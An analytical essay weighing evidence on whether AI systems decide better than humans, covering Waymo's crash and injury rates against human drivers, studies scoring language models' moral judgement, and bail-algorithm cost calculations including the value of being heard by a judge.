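Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. In June 2026 an SUV hit a Waymo at high speed while it waited at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Under this rule, the crash counts as one of Waymo's. The human benchmark also includes drivers who were not at fault, so the rule favours neither side in principle, and researchers don't have to decide who was to blame.

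A crash counts only if something touched the Waymo, because police records also leave out vehicles that weren't touched. The Machine Record describes a case in Miami Beach where another car hit a cyclist and pushed the bicycle into a stationary Waymo, which counts as contact. If a Waymo stopped suddenly and two other cars collided as they swerved around it, the crash would not count. Human drivers also cause such crashes without being recorded, but nobody knows whether they do so as often as driverless cars.

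### An independent check

Much of this evidence comes from Waymo or its partners, and Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluations. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, has since produced one. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024. They removed incidents that were not real crashes, or that happened off public roads or under manual control, which left 736. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22 percent of these to the police.

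Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, almost the same reduction as Waymo reports. The two figures are this close even though the human injury crash rate was 1.49 per million miles in this study and 3.77 in Waymo's benchmark, which makes it less likely that the reduction depends on Waymo's choices.

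The check is not fully independent, because Teoh and colleagues also relied on Waymo's mileage and on companies' own crash reports. Those reports can be incomplete. Cruise, a rival company, reached a settlement with the regulator after failing to report fully how one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. The results also varied by city, with Waymo's crash rate only 35 percent lower than the human rate in San Francisco and slightly higher in Austin, where it had just two crashes. Other companies do not publish enough mileage data to calculate their crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that federal data are not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

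### What can be said about deaths?

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes among driverless cars up to the end of 2024. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. At that rate, 50 million miles of human driving would produce about one fatal crash on average, and none about a third of the time.

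In the later figures, Waymo's category of serious injury "or worse", which includes deaths, contains about three crashes. So at most about three were fatal, unless there were others among the cases for which Waymo has not yet obtained a police report. At the same human rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes, and human drivers would have three or fewer by chance about 15 percent of the time. Waymo's cars are probably involved in fewer deaths per mile, but the evidence is much weaker than for injuries.

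Waymo also cites its own simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results fit the injury figures, although a simulation cannot reveal real-road problems that its designers did not think to include.

### Which drivers, and which miles?

Someone who accepts all these counts can still object that the human benchmark is too low, as Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) does. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues say that beating it does not by itself make a car safe. In contrast, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, argues in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less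 often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record.

The right benchmark depends on the question. A regulator setting a standard for a company may reasonably demand more than the human average. But working out what people lose by keeping human drivers requires comparing self-driving cars with the people who would otherwise drive, including drunk drivers. A careful, sober driver gives up less safety by driving himself than the average suggests. A tougher benchmark may not change much, though. In a study that Waymo cites of insurance claims over 25 million miles, its cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models.

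The choice of miles raises a similar problem, because an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) studied the mix of crashes across all driverless operators and found that someone was hurt in 14 percent of crashes with an empty driverless car, 44 percent with an occupied one and 66 percent with a human driver. Empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the gap in severity.

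Having fewer people at risk may be a real benefit, as Teoh and colleagues allow, unless empty taxis add to traffic. If half of all Waymo's miles were empty and only the others counted as useful, its injury rate would double to about 1.34 per million useful miles. That would still be 64 percent below the human benchmark, even without removing the miles that human taxi drivers cover between fares. Injury crashes would increase only if more than five Waymo miles replaced each human mile. Airbags also deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo had 82 percent fewer crashes in which one deployed.

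### The positive balance of risks

In 2017 the German transport ministry's ethics commission on automated driving published twenty guidelines. Under one, authorities should not license automated cars unless the cars are expected to do less harm than human drivers, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. The commission did not treat this as the only condition for approval, but it held that if the balance is positive, risks that engineers cannot remove are no reason to keep the cars off the road.

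A net reduction in deaths can hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians each year, and driverless cars would kill 30 of each. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 60, but pedestrian deaths would rise by half, and a pedestrian could fairly ask why she should face more danger so that others can be safer. Judging the cars only by total deaths would settle that question without anyone discussing it.

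Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that it is not enough for self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers on average. He says they must also not shift risk onto vulnerable people, and that a good average does not excuse a company whose car drives recklessly in a particular case. Similarly, a human driver who runs a red light and hits someone cannot defend himself in court by citing years of safe driving.

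Waymo's data allow a test of the worry about shifted risk. The table gives injury crashes over the 271.3 million miles.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
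| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Injuries fell for every kind of road user, so the ranking is the same however one weighs a pedestrian's injury against a passenger's. The earlier IIHS study could not confirm this for cyclists. It found a rate 1.19 times the human one, but that estimate was based on three crashes, and the true ratio could have been anywhere from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's larger and later count is better evidence.

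Front-to-rear crashes fell least, and they make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected of human drivers. The other driver usually runs into the Waymo. In Denver in August 2026, a driver hit a Waymo from behind while, according to the company, it was yielding to a pedestrian. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) reports that police cited the driver for following too closely. Among the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang studied, other vehicles hit driverless cars from behind about eight times as often as driverless cars hit the vehicle in front.

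Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40 percent less often per mile than human drivers' cars, although with only 13 such crashes they could not rule out a rate as high as the human one. This is some evidence against the concern that driverless cars protect pedestrians by braking in ways that surprise the drivers behind and put them at risk. Rear-end crashes now account for a larger share of injuries, but the total is much smaller, and fewer people are hurt in rear-end crashes than before.

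The categories are broad. The pedestrian count, for example, does not distinguish children from adults, so it could hide an increase in injuries to children. But even if all seven pedestrian crashes had injured children, children would be worse off only if human drivers would have injured children in fewer than seven of their 93 pedestrian crashes.

### What a crash rate leaves out

A crash rate omits driving failures that don't end in a crash. The Verge Today's *Waymo safety hub miles crashes robotaxi transparency* mentions driverless cars that blocked ambulances. In June 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported a recall of Waymo's cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. In October 2025, the federal regulator began investigating how Waymo's cars behaved around stopped school buses, and that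 December the company recalled its software because cars had driven past buses that were letting children on or off.

The school bus cases show how a crash rate can miss a danger. Teoh and colleagues note that the National Transportation Safety Board has opened an investigation into a Waymo that struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries. That collision counts toward the crash rate, but passing a stopped school bus when no child is crossing does not, even though it creates the kind of risk the law exists to prevent.

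Still, Waymo's cars had about 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, or one fewer for every 5 million miles. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), they drive more than 4 million miles a week. To cancel the benefit, blocked ambulances and other unrecorded dangers would have to kill or seriously injure an extra person roughly every eight days, which fire departments and regulators would be unlikely to overlook. The omissions justify demanding repairs and better records, but they do not make it reasonable to think that human drivers are safer on these streets.

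There is no obvious way to weigh some omitted outcomes against injuries. The cameras and other sensors that a driverless taxi needs make Waymo's crash records detailed, but they also record bystanders. Waymo's figures also leave out animals. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that after Waymo cars killed animals in San Francisco, the city supervisor Jackie Fielder urged California's lawmakers to let residents vote on whether such cars may operate in their communities. A resident can believe every number in the comparison and still vote no because she dislikes being filmed. She would have to accept that more people will be hurt, or argue that the company could provide the same safety while keeping fewer recordings.

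A crash rate also does not show who is held responsible for a death. When a reckless driver kills someone, the family can see that person stand trial. Waymo publishes no information about fault, which it calls a legal determination. A family may reasonably feel that a settlement with a company is not the same as a conviction, but few people would accept more deaths so that a person could be blamed for each one. Lawmakers can also hold companies responsible without requiring human drivers. The German commission expected responsibility to pass from drivers to manufacturers and operators.

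### Does anyone want to reserve driving?

The defenders' reply concerns moral decisions that people want to keep for humans, but such decisions are hard to find in an ordinary drive. Staying in lane, noticing a cyclist and stopping at a red light take skill and attention, and people agree on what counts as doing them well. People already leave these tasks to taxi drivers they have never met, without feeling that they have given up a decision that was theirs to make.

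The obvious exception is an unavoidable crash in which the car must hit one person or another. The German commission held that nobody can write a rule in advance that settles a choice between lives beyond ethical doubt, and it forbade choosing victims by age, sex or health. But reserving these cases for humans would protect very little. A driver with half a second to react does not weigh lives, and keeping him available for that moment would mean letting him drive all the other miles too, with all the crashes he would cause.

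Driving involves less obvious value judgements, such as how much distance to leave when passing a bicycle and how long to wait before edging into a crosswalk. More caution makes journeys slower, so a crash rate alone is not enough to determine how much caution is right. A human driver makes these choices by habit and may make them differently when late, while a company makes them once for thousands of cars. That gives the public good reason to take an interest in the settings, but few people would defend each driver's habits as a matter of conscience.

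Some people want to keep driving because they enjoy it or value the independence. They are defending a freedom to drive, not the view that only humans should make driving decisions. A lower crash rate does not show that the state should take that freedom away, just as the dangers of motorcycling do not show that it should ban motorcycles. The case for the freedom to drive is weaker, though, when the people at risk include pedestrians.

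Woods's argument about the harm of preferring human deciders gets some of its force from driving, where the figures are large and the metric is hard to dispute. Someone who wanted to reserve driving for humans could not minimize that harm by questioning the metric. But if hardly anyone regards driving as a moral decision that humans must make, the injuries that driverless cars could prevent result from slow adoption of a safer machine, not from reserving moral decisions for humans. A person who wants judges to decide bail can also support adopting driverless cars immediately.

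## Can AI be shown to judge better on moral questions themselves?

Most of the comparisons so far score a decision by its results, such as a missed court date, a death or a crash. People who want AI to make moral decisions could instead score the judgement itself. For example, they could ask whether a doctor or a language model is better at choosing which of two patients should get a kidney. If the model were better, defenders of human decisions could no longer reply that the metric had left out the moral question. Researchers have measured moral judgement in at least five ways, each of which rests on a disputable assumption.

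### Agreement with the majority

The simplest measure is how often a system gives the answer that most people give. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) applied it to choices between two patients who need the same kidney. The researchers took scenarios and human answers from earlier experiments and put the scenarios to nine language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

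When one patient had the stronger claim on every attribute, more than 90 percent of people typically chose that patient, and the models did too. People and models differed when attributes conflicted. People tended to care more about a patient's age than about drinking habits, while many models did the reverse. In scenarios that divide people, most models often favoured the patient most people didn't choose. They gave more weight than people did to expected years of life gained, and less to time spent waiting. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it far more often than the models did.

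Dickerson and colleagues treat these differences as misalignment. A utilitarian, who thinks the right choice is the one that does the most good, might call the extra weight on years of life an improvement. Measuring agreement with human opinion cannot show an improvement, because every departure from that opinion counts as an error. Dickerson and colleagues also trained the model Qwen-3-14B on 30 decisions from each of 132 people, which raised its accuracy in predicting their other decisions from 58 to 77 percent. The training brought the model closer to those people's judgments, whether or not the judgments were right.

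Even "agreement" needs a definition. If 70 percent of people would choose Patient A, a system could agree with them by always choosing A or by choosing A 70 percent of the time. The first policy overrules the minority every time, and the second makes a patient's chances depend on a random draw.

Using this yardstick to find the right answer assumes that the majority tends to be right. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if each person judges independently and is more likely than not to be right, a majority is more reliable than any one of its members. With 101 people judging independently, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time if each has a 60 percent chance of being right, but only about 2 percent of the time if each has a 40 percent chance. Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* that the members of a whole society could be more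 likely to be wrong than right on some moral questions, for example if their culture glorifies youth and so undervalues the old.

A majority may also be entitled to decide even if it is wrong, as in an election. But Schuster and Kilov point out that people who answer questions about imaginary patients have not deliberated together and cannot know what policy a system will learn from their answers.

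### Agreement with experts

Researchers might score AI against experts in ethics, on the grounds that expert judgment counts for more than a layperson's, as it does in medicine. An early program called MedEthEx learned from the verdicts of a professional medical ethicist. Schuster and Kilov note that it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and ethicists often disagree. A biopsy can settle a disagreement between two dermatologists about a mole, but no comparable test can settle a moral dispute.

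This yardstick assumes that moral experts exist and that other people can identify them. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that people who know moral arguments well and have time to think should reach sound conclusions more often than others. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked 586 members of the public to compare the answers that six language models, lay people and professional philosophers gave to 12 new moral scenarios. The raters did not judge the philosophers' answers significantly better than the lay people's on any of five measures. Either the philosophers had no special skill at these cases, or the raters could not recognize it.

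### What readers think of the advice

The best-known result in favour of AI comes from readers' ratings. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked 900 people to rate advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column. The advice came from either the columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, or GPT-4o. The Decoder reports that readers rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, with no significant difference in nuance. A researcher quoted by PsyPost described the advantage as slight.

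*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) describes a similar comparison using the older GPT-4, with 17 scholars and clergy among its 187 participants. Participants' ratings of how useful the two sources were did not differ significantly. When participants chose directly between two pieces of advice, they picked the AI's 57 percent of the time. The scholars and clergy picked it 55.5 percent of the time, but there were too few of them for that result to be reliable.

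These studies measure readers' approval, which is a good test only if readers can recognize good moral advice. It is more plausible that they can recognize it than that they could write it, since people can often follow an argument they would not have thought of. But approval can also depend on who readers are told wrote the advice. In a second experiment by Meincke and colleagues, readers favoured the columnist in 53.2 percent of choices when labels showed who had written the advice, and in 46.3 percent when labels did not.

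Style may also affect how people rate moral judgments. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations higher than those of university students, without knowing the source of either. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to how the model writes. That explanation fits Meincke and colleagues' study less well, because they gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate.

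### Rubrics for moral reasoning

For *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 53 people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for what good answers to 1,000 dilemmas should include or avoid. They weighted each criterion from minus 3 to plus 3, and another AI model marks the answers. One dilemma concerns an AI chess tutor whose students have stopped thinking for themselves shortly before a tournament. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) report that Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the harm to learning but did not weigh it in its answer. Across the benchmark, the models met over 80 percent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but fewer than half of those about integrating competing considerations.

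Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, scored the models' final answers, including those of newer models. They then rewrote 44 percent of the criteria, which they argued were too specific and broke the benchmark's own rules, and scored the answers again.

| Model | Original criteria | Rewritten criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
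| Qwen 3.5 9B | 72.4 | 89.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Average of 13 models | 70.9 | 89.3 |

The same answers can therefore look mediocre or excellent depending on the checklist's wording. The rewriting is also somewhat suspect, because GPT-5.4, which proposed the changes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reviewed them, were both among the models tested.

Scoring moral reasoning with a rubric assumes that the rubric lists the right considerations and weights them correctly. The scores also don't show which conclusion is right. To check that their criteria were fair, Chiu and colleagues had experts write careful answers to 30 dilemmas and had other experts defend the opposite conclusions. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, which is not a significant difference. Someone could therefore score well for reasoning thoroughly about who should get a kidney without having chosen the right patient.

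Those modest scores also make it hard to compare people with the models. The experts wrote only about 500 words per answer, and longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria. Zhu and Lazar say that without a proper human comparison, nobody can tell whether a model's score is below or above human level.

### Consistency

Researchers can also look for contradictions without knowing the right answers. If a judge thinks that A is worse than B and B is worse than C, the judge should think that A is worse than C, a property called transitivity. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested this by asking five models which of two wrongs was worse. The wrongs violated seven principles, including loyalty, sanctity and care for others' feelings.

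In 60 percent of the sets of choices, the models' answers fitted a single ranking at least loosely. Only 13 percent did when the test required a model to follow its ranking at least nine times in ten. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking or its contradictions in 26 of 30 comparisons. Averaging each model's answers made four of the five models appear to share almost the same sensible ranking, but that ranking often matched none of the model's separate sets of choices. Wasson and colleagues had the models answer without reasoning first, so they might do better if allowed to reason.

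This yardstick requires the weakest moral assumption of the five, which is that a good judge can compare any two wrongs. Someone who thinks that betraying a friend and desecrating a shrine have no common measure may still reject that assumption.

### Human opinion or moral theory

AI can learn from people and still surpass them at some tasks. Schuster and Kilov give the example of blurry faces. A system trained on clear photographs can identify a face that no human can make out, and researchers can check the answer because they know who is in the picture. They have no known correct answer to check against when the question is whether a 30-year-old or a 62-year-old should get a liver. If a model's answer differs from most people's, it may be better or worse than theirs, and researchers can't tell which by comparing the two.

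AI can still beat individuals on this kind of measure. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) compared three models with nearly 700 people who had labelled the moral content of texts, and the models typically ranked in the top quarter. But the standard came from the people's own labels, so the test can show that AI matches collective opinion more closely than most individuals do, but not that it is wiser than the collective.

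A moral theory offers a standard that does not depend on opinion. A utilitarian could score each choice by the good it does, and AI might then outscore everyone. But a Kantian, who thinks some acts are wrong however much good they do, would have no reason to accept the score. Chiu and colleagues also tested how well models reason within five named theories. The models averaged 65.9 percent on Kant's ethics, 64.8 percent on Bentham's utilitarianism, and 56.7 percent on David Gauthier's view that morality rests on agreements between self-interested people. These scores show how well the models apply each theory, but not which theory they should apply. Averaging the scores would not help, because someone would still have to decide how much each theory counts.

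People who want to show that AI judges moral questions better can compare its answers with human opinion, but this can show that AI matches that opinion, not that AI surpasses it. They can use a moral theory as the standard instead, but people who reject the theory can then reject the result.

### Could AI be better without a full theory?

People often recognize good and bad moral judgement without a complete theory of morality. One sign of good judgement is getting the facts right. A doctor who turns down a patient in the false belief that former drinkers never survive a transplant has judged badly by almost anyone's standards. An adviser who makes fewer such mistakes, and is no worse in other respects, is better however people weigh competing moral considerations. AI could do better in this way, but that wouldn't show how well it handles the conflicts that remain once the facts are clear.

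Noticing which considerations are relevant is closer to moral judgement, and people can agree that a consideration is relevant even when they disagree about how much it counts. The evidence is mixed. In Kilov and colleagues' first experiment, which used standard scenarios, the models did as well as lay people or better. When the researchers hid the relevant details among irrelevant ones, three of the six models did worse than lay people at picking them out.

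Those models are now old. Zhu and Lazar asked newer ones to write rubrics, and on a sample of dilemmas, three leading models covered 84 to 89 percent of the experts' points. In a wider comparison, models missed some of the experts' points but added more than twice as many of their own. Many of these additions were about presentation, such as connecting reasons to a conclusion. On consequences, harms and benefits, the experts and the models each listed about 900 points that the other did not.

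AI could also become more consistent than people one day, but it is not clearly so now. Wasson and colleagues cite research in which people's moral choices fit transitive rankings, though people also change their answers when the wording or order changes. PsyPost describes a study in which models were more biased than people towards doing nothing and, unlike people, were also biased towards one of the two answers "yes" and "no". Even perfect consistency would do little to show that AI judges better, because seven principles can be ranked in 5,040 orders without ties, all of them transitive.

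The critics' best argument appeals to reasons that people accept on reflection. Opponents of slavery were once a minority, but their arguments eventually persuaded most people. If people first rejected an AI's reasons and then accepted them after hearing the strongest objections, that would be some evidence that the AI had judged better than they had. The dilemma is too strict because people's considered opinions can correct their earlier ones.

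The surveys of advice record whether readers liked an answer, not whether they still approved of it after hearing a good counterargument, so they do not provide this evidence. Reflection may also leave people divided. Schuster and Kilov follow the philosopher John Rawls in expecting reasonable people in a free society to go on disagreeing about morality. In that case, AI could be shown to judge better only on questions where people's views converge.

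### What the defenders gain and lose

The case against outcome metrics is stronger for moral questions. Almost everyone wants fewer missed court dates, even though they are a poor measure of justice. A high rubric score or approval rating gives people much less reason to defer to AI than a drop in missed court dates would, because anyone who disputes the AI's moral judgement can dispute the rubric or the ratings on the same grounds.

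But defenders of human judgment also lose this way of showing that humans judge well. If nobody can establish that a model chose the right patient, the same is true of a doctor, who also weighs one claim against another, even if nobody writes the weights down. Defenders cannot dismiss readers' ratings when GPT-4o wins and then treat human moral insight as a proven advantage.

This matters because the reply from defenders of human decision-making depends on humans doing better on the goods that outcome metrics omit, and sound moral judgement was an obvious candidate. Defenders could point to more modest signs of it, such as knowing the facts, noticing what is relevant and avoiding contradictions, but they would then have to accept the result if AI did better on those. They could also give reasons that don't depend on who judges better, such as Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's view that only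 those who can stand trial should judge others. That view does not show that human decisions are any better.

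## Does a disputed metric make the cost of human decisions smaller, or only less certain?

When a metric is disputed, we are less certain how much good people lose by leaving a decision to humans, but the loss isn't necessarily smaller. Defenders of human decisions conclude that the measured gap between AI and people overstates this loss, because the metric rests on a choice others can reasonably dispute. But the gap could also understate it, just as a bag of flour may weigh more or less than a faulty kitchen scale shows.

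Philosophers distinguish evidence that a belief is false from evidence that undermines the reason for holding it. In *Undercutting Defeat*, McGrath (2021) imagines a reader who believes, because of a Buzzfeed report, that an official got someone to lie under oath. If two leading newspapers then independently report that the official did not do this, the reader has what McGrath, following the philosopher John Pollock, calls a rebutting defeater. If the reader instead learns that Buzzfeed relied on one anonymous source with a personal interest in the matter, he has an undercutting defeater. He has lost his reason to think the official guilty but has gained no reason to think him innocent.

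Showing that missed court dates are a disputable measure of good bail decisions makes it less certain that New York's judges do much worse than an algorithm. Rebutting that claim requires showing that a better measure would give a smaller gap. McGrath notes that one fact can sometimes do both. For example, biased arrest records can make an algorithm that learned from them look more accurate than it is, which is a reason both to distrust the measured gap and to expect a better measure to give a smaller one.

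### The cost as a sum

Suppose people agree on a list of outcomes that matter to a decision. For each outcome *i*, let Aᵢ be the result when AI decides and Hᵢ the result when humans do, counted so that a higher number is better. Let wᵢ be the weight of that outcome. The cost of reserving is then

C = Σ wᵢ (Aᵢ − Hᵢ).

C is what people lose by keeping the decision human, so a negative C is a gain. People who weight outcomes differently will get different values of C from the same results, so the published number is one value in a range. It overstates the cost only if it lies towards the high end of that range, which favours AI.

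Besides an algorithm that ranks all defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a warning that would appear whenever a judge was about to release someone with a high predicted risk. Such a warning can only increase the number of people jailed. At one of the thresholds they tried, if judges obeyed every warning, 29 more people would be jailed for every 1,000 defendants, and there would be about 13 fewer missed court dates, a drop of 11.8 percent.

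Anyone who counts only missed dates will say that a city without the warning loses 13 per 1,000 defendants. Now let d be the harm of one detention compared with one missed date. The cost becomes

C = 13 − 29d,

which is zero when d is about 0.45. Most people would probably think that weeks in jail do more harm than a missed court date, which puts d above 1 and C below −16. On that view the city is better off without the warning. Here the defenders are right, and the single-outcome figure has even the wrong sign.

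Other omissions make human decisions look less harmful than they are. When the algorithm that ranks all defendants jailed as many people as the judges did, it cut missed court dates by 28 per 1,000 defendants and rearrests by 21. A metric that counts only missed dates therefore understates, on these records, what the city loses by relying on judges. Where AI does better on every outcome that people have counted, as with Waymo's injury crashes, the whole range of estimates for the harm from human decisions is above zero.

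Being unsure about the weights is also no reason to expect a lower cost. Because C is a sum, its expected value depends only on the average weight a person gives each outcome. Someone who thinks d is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6 should have the same best estimate of C as someone who is certain it is 0.4. Doubt changes the estimate only if it changes an average weight, for example when someone who had ignored detention starts to give it some weight. Whether that raises or lowers C depends on who does better on detention.

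If a company tells a city to replace its judges because of one number that does not support that conclusion, the city has good reason to refuse. But the city can't then claim that its judges' decisions do little harm, because nobody has established how much they do. The judges will go on jailing people while that question stays open.

### When no weights are needed

Critics can sometimes avoid the argument about weights by showing that one way of deciding dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good on every outcome considered and better on at least one. Kleinberg and colleagues took this approach because they did not know how judges, or society, would weigh missed court dates against time in jail. They had their algorithm release as many defendants as it could without causing more missed dates than the judges' decisions did.

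| Per 1,000 defendants | Miss a court date | Detained |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 113 | 264 |
| Algorithm | 113 | 154 |

If m is the weight of a missed date and d is now the weight of a detention, the cost of leaving these decisions to judges is

C = m(113 − 113) + d(264 − 154) = 110d.

The cost of the human decisions does not depend on how bad a missed court date is, and it is positive as long as jailing someone for no benefit is considered bad. Two officials who agree on that should both prefer the algorithm, even if one is horrified by missed court dates and the other hardly minds them.

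The city could also reduce both missed dates and detentions. With 264 people in jail, the algorithm would reduce missed dates to 85. If the city used that setting for a random half of its cases and the more lenient setting for the rest, it would have about 99 missed dates and 209 detentions per 1,000 defendants.

Kleinberg and colleagues also found, in data from 40 large counties, that an algorithm trained on a single outcome did better than judges on every category of crime. This suggests that it does better "whatever the weights" given to each category.

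An algorithm that dominates on the listed outcomes does better however people might reasonably weigh them. But a defender of human decisions can add an outcome on which humans do better. For example, when the algorithm detained defendants at the same rate as the judges, it slightly raised the Black and Hispanic share of those in jail. Anyone who counts that share as an outcome can say that the algorithm no longer dominates.

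But designers can often respond by changing the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues built a version in which neither group's share of the jail population could exceed the lower of its share among defendants and its share under the judges. The groups' combined share fell to 80.4 percent, and missed court dates still fell by 22.7 percent. To make a lasting objection, defenders of human decisions need to identify something no redesign can provide, and an obvious candidate is being heard by the person who decides.

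### What would being heard have to be worth?

Let h be the value of being heard by a human decision-maker, measured in avoided detentions, so that an h of 1 would make one hearing worth as much as keeping one person out of jail. Suppose every defendant who comes before a judge receives this good and nobody receives it from the algorithm. For 1,000 defendants, the cost of reserving bail for judges is then

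C = 110 − 1,000h.

This is zero when h is 0.11, so the human system breaks even only if being heard is worth 0.11 of an avoided detention in every case. If it is worth more, the city gains by keeping its judges. If it is worth 0.05, the cost falls from 110 detentions per 1,000 defendants to the equivalent of 60, and the defenders can fairly say the original figure overstated it by 50.

Jail stays in New York averaged about two months, so 0.11 of a detention is about a week in jail. That is much easier to think about than whether a metric "captures what matters". Some people might accept a week in jail to have a judge rather than a computer decide whether to release them, particularly if they had something to explain that no record contains. But a week in jail seems a very large sacrifice for a brief hearing in which the judge asks nothing.

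The fewer defendants a judge really listens to, the more each hearing has to be worth. If the judge listens to only one in four, each of those hearings has to be worth 0.44 of a detention, or almost a month in jail. Defenders can also include benefits to other people in h, such as the public's confidence that someone is accountable for the decision. But critics can then add the algorithm's own benefits, such as treating defendants with the same record alike, which raise the value h has to reach.

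Someone who wants to know what being heard by a judge is worth should ask people who don't know which risk group they would be in, rather than defendants who already know their own records. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) reports that New York judges jailed about 10 percent of the defendants who posed almost no risk and released almost half of those with the highest predicted risk. The low-risk defendants who were jailed have an obvious reason to prefer the algorithm, and the highest-risk defendants have an obvious reason to prefer judges, whether or not the judges listened to them.

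Ludwig and colleagues call bail algorithms a "free lunch" because the savings from fewer detentions far exceed the cost of building the software. They estimate that avoiding one stay in jail is worth $3,200 to the defendant and saves the government $34,500. The break-even value of 0.11 of a detention is therefore worth about $350 to the defendant and $3,800 to the government, so being heard would have to be worth about $4,150 per case for the human system to break even.

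That figure depends on some doubtful choices. Ludwig and colleagues assume a stay of 115 days, so with stays of about two months the total would be closer to half as much. Only $2,200 of the $3,200 is for freedom itself, or about $19 a day. They derive this from an estimate of what defendants would pay to avoid jail, but a poor person can't offer much for either freedom or a hearing, however badly he wants to go home. Comparing the hearing directly with days in jail avoids this problem, because the comparison doesn't depend on what the defendant can pay.

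The break-even value also depends on how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Kleinberg and colleagues tried more pessimistic assumptions about defendants whom the algorithm would release but even the most lenient judges might not. The table shows what being heard would have to be worth under those assumptions.

| Their true risk of missing court | Algorithm detains, per 1,000 | Break-even value of being heard |
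|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 154 | 0.11 |
| Twice the prediction | 173 | 0.09 |
| Three times the prediction | 192 | 0.07 |
| All of them would miss court | 234 | 0.03 |

The working paper's percentages for the last row imply about 0.05 instead of 0.03. With either figure, a hearing would have to be worth only two or three days in jail to break even, and many people might think a good hearing is worth that. But that row's assumption is extreme. Even if these defendants were twice as risky as predicted, the break-even value would still be more than five days.

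### Differences in aims that look like differences in skill

All these calculations compare an algorithm with a human record, which most researchers build by pooling many people's decisions. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) shows that pooling can make people look less skilled than they are.

Suppose two doctors screen couples for pregnancies that are likely to go wrong. One dislikes false alarms and flags 10 percent of the pregnancies that will go well and 50 percent of those that will go wrong. The other is more cautious and flags 50 percent of the first group and 81 percent of the second. Suppose also that an algorithm set to either doctor's false alarm rate catches the same share of the pregnancies that will go wrong as that doctor does. The algorithm is then no better than either doctor.

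If the doctors see similar patients in equal numbers, together they flag 30 percent of the healthy pregnancies and catch about 66 percent of the risky ones. An algorithm set to flag the same share of healthy pregnancies could catch about 70 percent of the risky ones. The doctors predict as well as the algorithm and differ from each other only in how many false alarms they will accept to catch one more risky pregnancy. The algorithm looks better than "the average doctor" because each extra false alarm helps catch fewer additional risky pregnancies than the one before, so a single moderate setting does better than a mixture of a strict one and a lenient one.

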